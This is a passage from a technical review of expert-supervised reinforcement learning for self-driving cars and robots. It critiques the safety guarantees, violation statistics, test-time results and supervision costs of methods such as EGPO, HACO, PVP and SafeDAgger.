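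In practice, the switch permits some increase $\Delta$ at each step, and the estimates contain errors. Let $\overline Q_0$ be the backup's estimated risk at the start of a trip, and let $\zeta$ measure how far the estimates fall short of being cautious. The training-time guarantee is

$$\text{risk in shared driving} \le \overline Q_0 + \frac{\Delta+\zeta}{1-\gamma}$$

Risk here is a discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state, so it cannot exceed 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted increase of 0.05, the second term is 5, so the guarantee rules out no level of risk. To keep the added risk below 0.1, the sum of $\Delta$ and $\zeta$ must stay below 0.001.

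The estimates count as cautious if the risk assigned to an action is never lower than the discounted risk of the state it leads to. Suppose the network gives a swerve a risk of 0.02, but the swerve leads to a state where the backup's estimated risk is 0.10. The shortfall is $0.99\times0.10-0.02 = 0.079$, and dividing it by $1-\gamma$ gives 7.9. A single inconsistent estimate can therefore make the guarantee useless, even if the car almost never enters that state. Estimates that are too high don't have this effect, provided they are consistent with each other.

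Wagener and colleagues show that, with an exact model of the environment, each extra step of planning multiplies the shortfall by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, halving the shortfall takes 69 steps, or about seven seconds at ten steps per second. They also show that a designer can combine several backups by using the lowest risk estimate in each state. For example, one backup might brake while another steers onto the hard shoulder.

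Once the learner has finished training and drives without the backup, the guarantee limits its risk to the sum of the backup's own risk, the risk from the switch's tolerance and errors, and the risk added by imperfect learning.

TS2C's guarantee compares shared driving with the expert driving alone. It covers a version of the switch that evaluates the reward minus a weight $w$ times the cost. Write $C$ for a policy's expected discounted cost, $J$ for its return without the cost, and $\tau$ for the loss at which the expert takes over. Xue and colleagues apply their return bound to the combined reward and rearrange it:

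$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + \frac{\tau}{w(1-\gamma)} + \frac{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_E)}{w}$$

The main text multiplies the middle term by a factor based on the takeover rate, but the proof supports the bound only without that factor. The proof also mistakenly adds the cost to the reward instead of subtracting it. The formula above corrects both errors.

At the experiments' threshold of 1.2, a weight of 10 allows 12 extra discounted violations, and a weight of 100 allows 1.2. The paper doesn't list the weight used in its experiments, so readers cannot calculate the bound for them. The last term also allows more violations when shared driving earns more reward than the expert, as may happen when the learner overtakes a slow car. With a weight of 10, earning 30 points more allows another three violations.

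The bound holds for an expert of any skill, but a bad expert has a large $C(\pi_E)$. It also doesn't assume that the expert can rescue the car from every state, because hopeless states have low values and the switch can block actions that lead to them. However, it requires exact Q-values in every state the learner reaches. Even with exact values, many steps can each lose slightly less than the threshold and together bring the car into a state where the expert cannot help. SAILR has the same weakness.

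Xue and colleagues argue that their safety bound, like their return bound, grows only with $1/(1-\gamma)$, while EGPO's grows with the square of that factor. The direct argument also removes the square from EGPO's bound, so the advantage of Xue and colleagues' bound comes from EGPO's proof and not from its switch.

### Violations with a program as the expert

In EGPO's main experiment, training lasted about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and the cost per trip stayed near zero throughout. It was lower than the expert's own cost, which is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it.

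The switch may explain this. An expert that drives alone carries out all its random choices, including the rare ones, but the switch rejects such actions when the learner proposes them. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the switch would reject about 0.3% of the expert's own steering choices, or nearly one per trip. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Weaker experts led to more collisions during training, which they see as support for their theorem. The theorem does predict this pattern, but almost any system in which the expert sometimes drives would show it too, so the result doesn't test whether the theorem's limit is the right size.

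EGPO's near-zero count also excludes the collisions its expert had while learning to drive by reinforcement learning, with batches of 160,000 steps and a long training time. The omission hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real road someone would first have to obtain a competent driving program without those crashes.

The same problem affects other comparisons. Xue and colleagues report no safety violations in training for behaviour cloning, but an expert has to drive to produce the recordings. EGPO's expert recorded 250,000 steps for the imitation methods in that study, and at the collision rate it had in testing, it would have had about 1,250 collisions. TS2C had fewer safety violations in training than EGPO, but a full count has to include those from its unprotected warm-up.

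### Violations with a person as the expert

Peng and colleagues compared EGPO's human-supervised run with two constrained learners that had no supervisor:

| Method | Total violations | Steps driven | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO with a person | 6.14 | 15,000 | 0.41 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 285.1 | 200,000 | 1.4 |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrangian | 452.5 | 185,000 | 2.4 |

EGPO's total is 46 and 74 times lower than the other two, mostly because its training is much shorter. Its rate per step is only about 3.5 and 6 times lower.

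The HACO experiments show this even more clearly. Li and colleagues gave the unsupervised learners a million steps each:

| Method | Total violations | Steps driven | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30 | 30,000 | 1.0 |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 20,000 | 1.9 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 77 | 20,000 | 3.9 |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrangian | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | 1.8 |
| Soft actor-critic, fixed penalty | 2,768 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 |
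| Constrained policy optimization | 4,360 | 1,000,000 | 4.4 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 11,640 | 1,000,000 | 11.6 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 24,340 | 1,000,000 | 24.3 |

Li and colleagues list 50,000 steps for HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression, but 30,000 of those were human driving recorded beforehand. The collision rates in the table are based only on the 20,000 steps of shared driving that followed. If the collision totals include collisions from the recordings, these two rates are too high.

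HACO had 61 times fewer violations than the safest unsupervised learner, mostly because it drove 33 times fewer steps. Its rate of violations per step was 1.8 times lower. The total is what matters to someone who has to pay for the damage, since a method that learns in fewer steps has less time to crash. But the total is a misleading measure of how well a supervisor protects the car while it drives.

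The rates are not a fair test of protection either, and here the error probably favours the unsupervised learners. Their rates are averages over a million steps, including a long period when they could already drive fairly well, while HACO's rate covers only the first 30,000 steps, when a learner knows least. A fair comparison would use an unsupervised learner's violations in its own first 30,000 steps, but neither paper reports that number.

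HACO is more directly comparable with HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression, because people supervised all three methods. But the two older methods had only one run each. HACO's total had a standard deviation of 11 across its three runs, so its lead over HG-DAgger's 38 could easily be chance. Its lead over Intervention Weighted Regression's 77 is less likely to be chance.

Several of these totals are not whole numbers. The original table lists 38.35 violations for HG-DAgger's only run, and EGPO's total is 6.14 collisions. Peng et al. and Li et al. presumably calculated these totals from averages per trip. This matters little when comparing 30 with 1,840, but it is another reason to give little weight to the difference between 30 and 38.

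Imitation learning is still dangerous if the learner has to drive unsupervised. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the learner's driving from the expert's, and rewards the learner when that network mistakes its driving for the expert's. The GAIL learner committed about 3,700 violations. The 36,000 steps listed for GAIL measure its dataset of human driving rather than how far the learner drove, so they can't be used to calculate a comparable violation rate.

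HACO's violation rate was also high in absolute terms. Its 30 violations happened in about 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, with a person watching the whole time and driving for more than a quarter of the steps. Many may have been minor, since hitting a traffic cone counts as much as hitting a car, but such a session would still be too dangerous to run on a public road.

The violation rate also gives an estimate of how often the supervisors made mistakes. One violation per 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted score of about 0.1. By the direct argument, $\epsilon+\kappa$ must then have averaged at least about 0.001, so in roughly one step out of 1,000 a supervisor mistakenly caused a collision or failed to prevent one.

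### Violations in robotics

Wagener and colleagues report that SAILR was orders of magnitude safer during training than the three constrained methods on the two simulated robots. They ran each method ten times on the point robot and eight times on the half-cheetah, but show the exact counts only in plots.

CSC, one of the three competing methods, also blocks actions during training. It learns a deliberately pessimistic estimate of each action's risk and uses it to decide which actions to block. It still committed far more violations than SAILR, so filtering alone is not enough. However, the two methods also train the learner differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the switch.

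In most versions of SAILR, the switch was given a model of the robot's motion, so it could simulate what the backup would do before accepting an action. A car would lack this advantage because its switch would also have to predict how other drivers respond, and errors in that prediction could be much larger than errors in a model of a robot's own motion.

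## How safely the learner drives without the expert

A learner can have few collisions in training and still drive badly, because the expert may have prevented others. Suppose a learner proposes one action per trip that would cause a crash, and the switch blocks 99 out of 100 such actions. The car then crashes on about one in 100 trips during training, but on every trip without the expert. The takeover rate would not reveal the problem, because if a trip lasts 250 steps and each takeover lasts five, the expert drives only 2% of the time.

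The theorems behind EGPO and HACO bound the failures of the mixed policy, and neither contains a term for the learner driving alone. SAILR's guarantee extends to the learner, but at realistic settings it is too loose to rule out much.

The learner's training data may also lack the most dangerous states, because the expert took over before the car reached them. The reliable way to check the learner's safety is to test it without the expert, counting crashes and other safety failures.

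### EGPO on 50 unfamiliar roads

Peng and colleagues put EGPO and its competitors through the usual MetaDrive test, in 50 new scenes without the guardian. They trained each method except the expert five times:

| Driver | Success rate | Cost per trip | Trips finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.35 | 29–85% |
| EGPO's expert | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 1.26 ± 0.57 | 0–86% |
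| Conservative Q-learning | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.30 | 48–72% |
| DAgger | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.67 ± 0.23 | 0–66% |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrangian | 0.65 ± 0.14 | 2.21 ± 1.08 | 0–65% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 44–57% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.43 ± 0.21 | 1.03 ± 0.34 | 0–43% |

The paper does not report the figures in the last column, but they can be bounded from its averages. A collision does not end a trip, so a car can hit several cones and still count as successful. EGPO averaged 0.56 violations per trip, so at most 56% of its trips had any violations. Since 85% of trips succeeded, at least 85 − 56 = 29% reached the destination without a violation. The upper limit of 85% would apply if all the violations happened on failed trips.

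EGPO's learner finished about as many trips as its expert, with fewer than half as many violations. Peng and colleagues don't explain why. This may be because training penalizes the learner for actions the expert would rarely take, so it learns the expert's usual driving without the occasional odd choice.

The learner also did far better than the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, which uses the same algorithm without an expert. But 200,000 steps is little training for a learner without help. In the single-map trial with a human expert, Peng and colleagues let the constrained learner train until it had caught up. It then finished 94% of its trips with a cost of 0.06, compared with 90% and 0.12 for EGPO. The human expert finished 95% of 20 trips, with a cost of 0.30. The two learners' results are too close to rank, and they suggest that the expert made learning faster without making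 the final driver safer.

### Why cost needs success and speed beside it

Behaviour cloning had the lowest cost in the table, but it drove at an average of 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the cloned policy needed less than a third of EGPO's distance to stop. Peng and colleagues blame its poor success rate on conservative driving.

The clone failed on 43% of trips but had only 0.13 violations per trip, so at least 30% of its trips ended short of the destination without any recorded violation. Leaving the road apparently counts as a violation, because the EGPO learner that drove off the road on every trip had a cost of exactly 1.00. The clone therefore probably ran out of time on the trips it failed without a violation. It more likely stopped somewhere and never set off again than just drove slowly, because a car moving steadily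 at 15 km/h would cover more than a kilometre before the time limit, about three times the usual trip.

EGPO's learner therefore made more progress than the clone, but it was not safer, even after allowing for distance. If a metre of progress earns about one point of reward, EGPO had roughly 1.5 violations per kilometre and the clone 0.4. The published averages don't show which of the two finished more trips without a violation, because the ranges in the table overlap.

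The same effect appears within a single algorithm, PPO. EGPO's expert, a Lagrangian PPO policy trained for much longer, finished twice as many trips as the ordinary version but had a higher safety cost, 1.26 compared with 1.03. A car that fails early drives less far, so it has fewer chances to hit something. Dividing the cost by the success rate reverses the order, giving 1.5 violations per completed trip for the expert and 2.4 for the ordinary version.

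Cost alone can make a useless driver look better than a useful one. The HACO variant that stayed near its starting point never reached a destination, but its cost was 0.42, well below the full method's.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports a success rate and a crash rate, which is the share of trips that end in a collision. Its driving expert succeeded on about 80% of trips and crashed on about 10%, so the other 10% must have failed in some other way. Because both rates are shares of the same trips, they are easier to combine than a success rate and an average collision count, although the crash rate excludes collisions that don't end a trip.

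### HACO and the unsupervised learners

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test for HACO, again in 50 new scenes. Peng and colleagues later added PVP and an unsupervised learner trained with TD3, the algorithm on which PVP builds:

| Driver | Help during training | Success rate | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 0.98 | 0.16 ± 0.61 |
| PVP | Person | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.15 |
| HACO | Person | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.31 |
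| Soft actor-critic, fixed penalty | None | 0.82 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 1.18 |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrangian | None | 0.73 ± 0.29 | 0.72 ± 0.49 |
| TD3 | None | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Person | 0.64 | 3.39 |

HACO was not safer at test time than the constrained learner. Its average cost was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the constrained learner, and the spread in both is several times the difference. HACO's success rate was higher on average and varied much less between runs (±0.04 versus ±0.29). That consistency is useful to someone who can do only one training run, but the estimate is based on three runs for HACO and five for the constrained learner.

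PVP offers a closer comparison because the same algorithm was also run without human help. Human help raised the success rate from 0.70 to 0.86 but nearly doubled the cost, from 0.47 to 0.90. Some of the increase may come from travelling further, but PVP still had more violations per completed trip, about 1.05 compared with 0.67. In these results, the unsupervised learners ended up at least as safe as those trained under protection, after a million steps in which they could crash and learn from it.

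HACO's learner also drove slowly in the tests that counted its violations, because it had picked up the supervisors' habit of braking. Li and colleagues name this timid driving as a limitation but report no speeds, so it is unclear how many more violations HACO would have if it drove as fast as the unsupervised learners.

Later results vary widely. When the PVP researchers retrained HACO with a keyboard, its cost was 1.65 and it finished only 14% of its trips. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) retrained PVP and got a cost of 0.65 and a success rate of 0.80. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports a cost of 0.16 for its method, C-HAC, which would match the human driver in the table. But human drivers' costs also vary, and those who recorded the C-HAC paper's demonstrations had a cost of 0.39.

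The PVP study saved each learner at several stages of training, tested every saved version and reported the best score. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, because it is partly due to luck.

### A new town in CARLA

Li and colleagues also trained HACO in one CARLA town and tested it in another. The input was a top-down map of the surroundings, with roads and vehicles already labelled, so the learner did not have to interpret camera images. The comparison was plain PPO, with no constraint on collisions:

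| Learner | Success rate | Violations | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 0.35 | 11.84 | 1,579 |
| PPO | 0.35 | 80.84 | 1,591 |

The two learners had the same success rate and reward, but PPO had almost seven times as many violations. The clone in MetaDrive also did well on one measure and badly on another, with a low safety cost but a poor success rate.

The result favours HACO, but it is weak evidence of safe driving in a new town. Both learners failed on 65% of trips, and HACO's 12 violations are far too many for any real use. The paper gives no spread for either result. A constrained baseline would have been a fairer comparison, since in the same study's MetaDrive tests PPO had 3.41 violations per trip with a fixed penalty and 1.18 with the Lagrangian constraint. The PVP study retrained HACO in CARLA and reached a success rate of 0.40, but did not report violations for that test.

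### Keeping the switch after training

If the learner is not safe alone, the car could keep the switch after training, as SafeDAgger's safety policy allows. Zhang and Cho tested every learner alone and with the switch. The learner trained only by cloning the expert did badly alone but completed every lap with the switch.

In traffic, the expert drove 11% of the time, or about six and a half minutes an hour. It could take over instantly at any moment because it was a program with exact data from the simulator. No such program exists for real roads, and if one did, it could do all the driving. On a real road, the expert would have to be a person, who needs notice before taking over, or a simpler fallback program.

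After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner no longer needed the switch, and Zhang and Cho call its unassisted driving perfect. They tested it for up to three laps on each of three tracks, so "perfect" means nine laps without leaving the road. If laps are independent, a learner that fails on one lap in four would still complete nine in a row about 7.5% of the time.

Human help after training is already normal for robots on pavements. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a wheeled robot on 16 urban routes totalling 2.8 kilometres. When the robot struggles, a person can sketch a path on its camera image, set a direction and speed, or type an instruction. The robot still does the detailed steering. *ChairNav* (2026) describes a self-driving wheelchair whose user takes over when necessary. Both machines are much slower than cars, which gives the person more time to react.

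### Counting assisted trips

All the AURA routes could be completed because a person was ready to step in, so a success rate would not have measured how well the robot drove alone. Ma and colleagues report that people operated the robot for 1.73% of the time with AURA, compared with 9.74% with NoMaD, an earlier navigation program. The share of autonomous driving time that was valid was only slightly higher with AURA, at 89.3% compared with 89.0%. The paper also lists 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres, or about one every six metres. This is hard to reconcile with a human share of 1.73% and may be an error in the units.

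A trip with a takeover should count as assisted even if the learner drives the last kilometre alone, because the learner might never have reached that kilometre by itself. But assisted trips should not all count as failures, since some takeovers are unnecessary. Suppose a car makes 100 trips. The expert never takes over on 55 of them, and 53 of those reach the destination. The car would also have completed those 53 trips without the switch, but the 45 assisted trips might have succeeded or failed. Its unassisted success rate on these trips is therefore between 53% and 98%, and only a test without the switch can narrow that range.

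When Ren and colleagues replayed recorded takeovers in simulation without the driver, the original driving model passed 71% of the scenes, so a large share of the takeovers may have been unnecessary. In one of the failures, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path, and the model braked at only about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. A trip in which a driver had to prevent such a collision should not count towards the model's success.

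The problem is worse on long trips. ChairNav's wheelchair covered a 1.6-kilometre route with an average of 57 metres between takeovers, or about 28 takeovers in one trip. If each takeover prevented a failure and they occurred at random, the wheelchair would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finishing the route without help. Many takeovers were probably for comfort or caution, but the record contains no unassisted trip that could confirm this.

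Takeover statistics can also improve by different amounts. After ChairNav's developers retrained the wheelchair on recorded takeovers, the distance between takeovers almost doubled, from 29 to 57 metres, but the share of autonomous driving rose only from 91.8% to 93.4%. Takeovers were about half as frequent per metre, but the average takeover must have been more than 50% longer. Each figure comes from a single recorded trip, so the improvement is uncertain.

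In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat safety and independence from human help as separate measures. They point out that fewer interventions reduce the burden of supervision, but withholding necessary help can make a system less safe.

Simple rules in the code can also help the learner. Many driving programs in CARLA use a "creep" rule that gets the car moving again after it has stopped for too long. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports results for its driving model, TakeVLA, with and without such rules. TakeVLA's driving score was 4.9 points higher than that of SimLingo, the model it builds on, in the main comparison, and 7.3 points higher without the creep rule, which had been compensating for a weakness in SimLingo.

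### Missed alarms and short notice

A switch in the finished car prevents a crash only if it raises the alarm and the expert then succeeds. Let $r$ be the number of crashes the learner would have per thousand hours if it drove alone. If the alarm detects a share $p$ of the dangerous moments in time, and the expert rescues the car in a share $q$ of those, the remaining number is

$$r\,(1-pq) + h$$

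where $h$ is the number of crashes that handovers themselves cause, for example when a startled driver steers too sharply. With $r = 10$, $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.5$ and $h = 0$, 5.5 crashes remain. A very good alarm then prevents fewer than half of the crashes, because the driver often cannot use it.

Predicting when a driver needs to take over is difficult. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested an alarm on 308 takeovers in everyday driving. At one setting, the alarm detected 102 takeovers (33%) and gave false alarms in 2.3% of ordinary stretches of driving. In 61 cases (20%), it came at least one second before the driver acted. A more sensitive setting detected 57% of takeovers but gave false alarms in 10% of ordinary stretches. If a car evaluated a new stretch every ten seconds, the two settings would produce about 8 and 36 false alarms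 an hour.

In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish detecting a takeover from anticipating one. They recorded 173 drivers using driver assistance in their own cars, with cameras facing the road and the driver. Programs could detect the start of a takeover largely from the driver's own movements of the wheel and pedals, but an alarm that depends on those movements can't warn a driver who hasn't noticed the danger. When Wang and colleagues withheld those signals and ended the recording before the driver acted, every program scored close to chance.

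These studies predict takeovers, which drivers make for many reasons besides danger, such as leaving a motorway. An alarm designed for imminent collisions might do better. But if dangerous moments were as hard to predict as takeovers in general, $p$ would be about 0.33, and two-thirds of the crashes would still happen even if the driver never failed.

Short notice lowers $q$. A car approaching the broken-down van at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop under hard braking. If the alarm comes three seconds before impact, the van is 60 metres away, and a driver who takes one second to react still has 40 metres to stop. With one second's notice, the van is 20 metres away, and even instant braking is too late.

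Drivers can make up for missed alarms by watching the road constantly, as current driver assistance requires, but then the switch saves them little effort. If they rely on the alarm and look away, no one is supervising the car whenever an alarm is missed.

### When the fallback is a program

According to *TakeAD* (2025), deployed driving systems ask the driver to take over when an event exceeds their abilities or a preset safety threshold. In *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, Patel (2025) writes that if nobody responds, a highly automated car should continue with reduced functions and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, staying in its lane and finally stopping at the side of the road. A program that takes over instead of a human driver needs no notice, which removes the reaction time, but the car still needs a safe fallback.

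*AutoAgent0* (2026) scores each planned path and follows only those that pass a test. If none passes, the system searches for a recovery path, which must pass the same test. While the car follows the recovery path, the system keeps looking for new hazards and can interrupt the recovery. If no acceptable path exists, the car brakes. This braking does not have to pass the test, so the assurance of safety is weakest in the most difficult situations.

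A fallback can also fail even when it starts on time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 episodes in which a monitored car failed after randomly introduced faults. The fallback controller activated in all 30 but could not recover. The monitor detected the problem late or not at all in nine episodes, and in the other 21 the fallback failed despite a timely alarm. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the 30 failures.

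*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a runtime shield to learned driving policies in simulation. Its theory assumes that a feasible fallback action always exists. EGPO's theorem makes the same kind of assumption about its expert. The paper warns that a shield can create unjustified confidence in an unvalidated policy.

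## How much driving and expert time the methods need

An expert who prevents crashes has to be there while the learner drives, so protection has a price. Most papers report it as sample efficiency, the performance a learner reaches for a given number of steps driven. By this measure the savings look enormous: HACO's learner trained for 30,000 steps, while the unsupervised learners in the same study trained for a million. But the number of steps driven is only one of four costs:

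- the steps driven in the environment, whoever is in control
- the steps in which the expert acts, by driving or by labelling a state with the right action
- the time the expert has to watch, ready to take over
- the cost of obtaining the expert

A person who supervises HACO for 50 minutes drives for only about 14 of them but has to keep watching for the other 36. A program can supervise indefinitely with almost no human time, but someone has to write or train it first.

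The table also covers H-DSAC, the method of *From Learning to Mastery*, which is a variant of PVP. A group at Tianjin University trained it in simulation and on a real vehicle.

| Method | Steps driven | Steps in which the expert acts | Time the expert watches | Obtaining the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | roughly 300,000 or more | 70,000, plus the first recordings | none, but must be ready | hand-written program |
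| EGPO | 200,000 | about 16,000 | every step | reinforcement learning, in batches of 160,000 steps |
| EGPO with a person | 15,000 | a small part | 25 to 50 minutes | a person who can drive |
| TS2C | 200,000 to 250,000 | up to about 60,000 | every step after the warm-up | reinforcement learning, but a weak expert is enough |
| HACO in MetaDrive | 30,000 | 8,316 | about 50 minutes | a person who can drive |
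| HACO in CARLA | 8,000 | no figure | about 10 minutes | a person who can drive |
| PVP, as the Tianjin group ran it | 50,000 | 15,700 | about 83 minutes | a person who can drive |
| H-DSAC in MetaDrive | 50,000 | 14,800 | about 83 minutes | a person who can drive |
| H-DSAC on a real vehicle | 100,000 | no figure | 2 to 2.8 hours | a safety driver |
| PPL | 10,000 | no figure | about 12 minutes | a person who can drive |
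| AIM | about 8,300 | about 2,000 | two trips, then on request | a driving program |
| Soft actor-critic without an expert | 1,000,000 | 0 | none | nothing |

Several entries are estimates. The 83 minutes is based on an assumed rate of ten steps per second, as in HACO. EGPO's 16,000 is based on the assumption that takeovers stay at their limit of 20 steps in a trip of about 250 steps. AIM's 8,300 is its allowance of 2,000 expert steps divided by its takeover rate of 24%.

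### Expert effort that the headline figures leave out

Zhang and Cho measure how much a method relies on the expert by counting queries, the states for which the expert has to supply an action. In their experiment, DAgger recorded up to 390,000 states in each of three rounds, or about 1.17 million in total, and would normally need the expert's action for every one. SafeDAgger kept 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 states, or 6% of that total.

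However, Zhang and Cho trained DAgger on random samples of 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 states, so it had the same number of labels as SafeDAgger. Anyone using a random sample can draw it first and query the expert only about those states. The experiment therefore shows that labels from the frames SafeDAgger selects are more useful than labels from random frames, but it did not measure how many queries each method needs to produce an equally good driver.

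SafeDAgger also needs extra driving to collect its labels. After the initial cloning, about 22% of the training frames exceeded the threshold. At that rate, collecting 30,000 labels takes about 135,000 frames of driving, or 75 minutes at the simulator's 30 frames per second. If the switch selects only 11% of frames, as it did in traffic on the test tracks, collecting the same number of labels takes more than two and a half hours. Each label therefore requires more driving as the learner improves. The extra driving matters little in a simulator, but a real car would need fuel and someone to watch it throughout.

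TS2C's low takeover rate is similarly misleading because it leaves out the 50,000 warm-up steps, when the expert did all the driving. Xue and colleagues kept the average rate below 5%, so the expert took over for at most 10,000 of 200,000 steps after that warm-up is set aside. If EGPO's takeovers stayed near their limit, its expert drove much less in total than TS2C's, despite a higher takeover rate. EGPO's expert would have had to drive 30% of the time to match TS2C's maximum total of 60,000 steps.

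### Savings compared with unaided learners

Four comparisons give very different savings in steps driven:

| Experiment | With a person | Without an expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, one map | 15,000 | 185,000 | 12 |
| H-DSAC, MetaDrive | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| HACO, MetaDrive | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 33 |
| HACO, CARLA | 8,000 | 500,000 | 63 |

Only the EGPO comparison gives the steps that two learners took to reach a similar success rate, 90% with the person's help and 94% without it. In the other comparisons, the larger number is how long the researchers chose to train the unaided learner, so the table would list a million steps even if that learner stopped improving after 400,000.

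The choice of algorithm also affects the ratio. The CARLA experiment compared HACO with PPO, which learns from each batch of driving data and then discards it, while HACO keeps its data and reuses them. Li and colleagues suggest that PPO uses its steps less efficiently than soft actor-critic. Some of the 63-fold reduction would therefore remain if nobody supervised either learner.

Needing fewer steps may not save time in a simulator. MetaDrive runs at up to 300 frames per second, so if each frame is one step, it can simulate a million steps in 56 minutes, about as long as a HACO session, without anyone at the wheel. Updating the networks takes additional time, but researchers can also run several copies of the simulator at once. Peng and colleagues used eight parallel workers for each training run, so their 11 hours of driving could be completed in less time. A person can supervise only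 one car, in real time. Training with a real car would involve real crashes, and a million steps would take 28 hours at ten steps per second.

Supervision also takes less expert time than cloning. In EGPO's human experiment, a clone trained on 15,000 steps of human driving completed none of its test trips. EGPO completed 90% on the same map after 15,000 steps in total, and the person drove only a small part of them. In Li and colleagues' test, a clone trained on an hour of human driving, or 36,000 steps, completed 1% of its trips. In the Tianjin group's test, a clone trained on 50,000 steps completed none. The clone in the main EGPO experiment completed 57%, but it was trained on 250,000 steps driven by a program.

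Some supervised methods need recordings of human driving before supervision can begin. Li and colleagues found that HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression could not learn the basics from 10,000 or even 20,000 steps of human driving, so they recorded 30,000. HACO's learner starts untrained and begins to learn after 100 steps.

### Training on real vehicles

H-DSAC keeps PVP's fixed values of +1 and −1. But where PVP's network gives each action a single value, H-DSAC's gives a mean $Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describe a range of possible values. For the person's action, training then moves the mean in proportion to

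$$\frac{1-Q}{\sigma^2}$$

With a mean of 0.5, the correction is 2 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 0.125 if $\sigma$ is 2, so the learner changes its estimates less where the values are uncertain. In MetaDrive this made no measurable difference to the success rate, which over three runs was 83% for H-DSAC (with a spread of 5 points) and 80% for PVP (with a spread of 3 points).

The Tianjin group then trained an unmanned ground vehicle on campus roads, among pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. It had to follow a series of checkpoints and avoid obstacles. A driver could take control with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The policy started untrained and chose its steering and acceleration ten times a second:

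| Steps | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | Almost random driving, frequent takeovers |
| 10,000–40,000 | Fewer takeovers; the vehicle began to drive straight, but its speed fluctuated |
| About 50,000 | More complex traffic, and a sharp rise in takeovers |
| About 60,000 | Fewer takeovers again |
| About 80,000 | The vehicle completed the route without a takeover |

At ten steps per second, 80,000 steps take 2 hours 13 minutes and the full 100,000 take 2 hours 47 minutes. The paper reports about two hours for the whole run.

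In testing, the vehicle completed the training route and gave way to a crossing pedestrian. On a second campus route, it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. The paper shows the takeovers only as a curve and doesn't report the number of test trips, the success rate or the number of collisions on the road. The experiment shows that a person can train a driving policy from scratch on real roads in an afternoon, but not how reliably that policy drives.

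The two hours also exclude the time spent developing the systems the learner relied on. The vehicle's detection software turned its laser-scanner data into 240 distances to nearby objects, and a navigation system supplied its position. The learner received these distances along with the next 30 checkpoints, so it did not have to learn to recognise a pedestrian in an image.

Even so, training on a road would be too dangerous without supervision. Distributional soft actor-critic, the algorithm H-DSAC builds on, took a million steps in MetaDrive to reach 77% without a person, and had about 7,400 collisions during that training.

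The 2025 paper *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* applied PVP itself to a real four-legged robot and a real wheeled delivery robot. Training took no more than 15 minutes and used no reward or pre-trained policy. The robots and tasks differ too much from the campus vehicle for this result to show that PVP learns faster than H-DSAC. In 2021, Peng and colleagues planned a similar test of EGPO, in which a person would steer a ground robot remotely through its camera, but they reported no results.

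### What a trained expert costs

EGPO's 200,000 steps do not include training its expert. The expert was trained in batches of 160,000 steps, each almost as long as EGPO's whole training run, and Peng and colleagues do not state how many batches it needed.

Suppose the expert takes $N_E$ steps to train, each learner takes $N_L$ steps with the expert and $N_0$ steps without it, and $n$ learners use the same expert. The expert saves steps overall if

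$$N_E + nN_L < nN_0$$

With $N_L = 200{,}000$ and $N_0 = 1{,}000{,}000$, each learner saves 800,000 steps, or five of the expert's batches. An expert that took 50 batches to train would have to train more than ten learners before it reduced the total number of steps.

The expert probably needed more than five. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a Lagrangian PPO learner completed only 51% of its test trips after a million steps, while EGPO's expert, which used the same algorithm, completed 86%. Training the expert and its first learner therefore probably took more driving in total than training a learner without an expert would have.

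Collisions also accumulate over a batch. At the Lagrangian PPO learner's rate of 11.6 violations per 1,000 steps, one of the expert's batches would contain about 1,860, roughly as many as Lagrangian soft actor-critic had in its entire million steps.

Someone who only wanted a car to reach its destination could have used the expert, which completed about as many trips as the learner, and skipped the other 200,000 steps. The main experiment makes more sense as a test of the method with a program standing in for a person, since Peng and colleagues hoped to develop the method with people.

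A program is sometimes worth using as the expert because the learner can learn to drive without the data the program needs. SafeDAgger's learner drives from camera images, while its expert needs exact data from the simulator.

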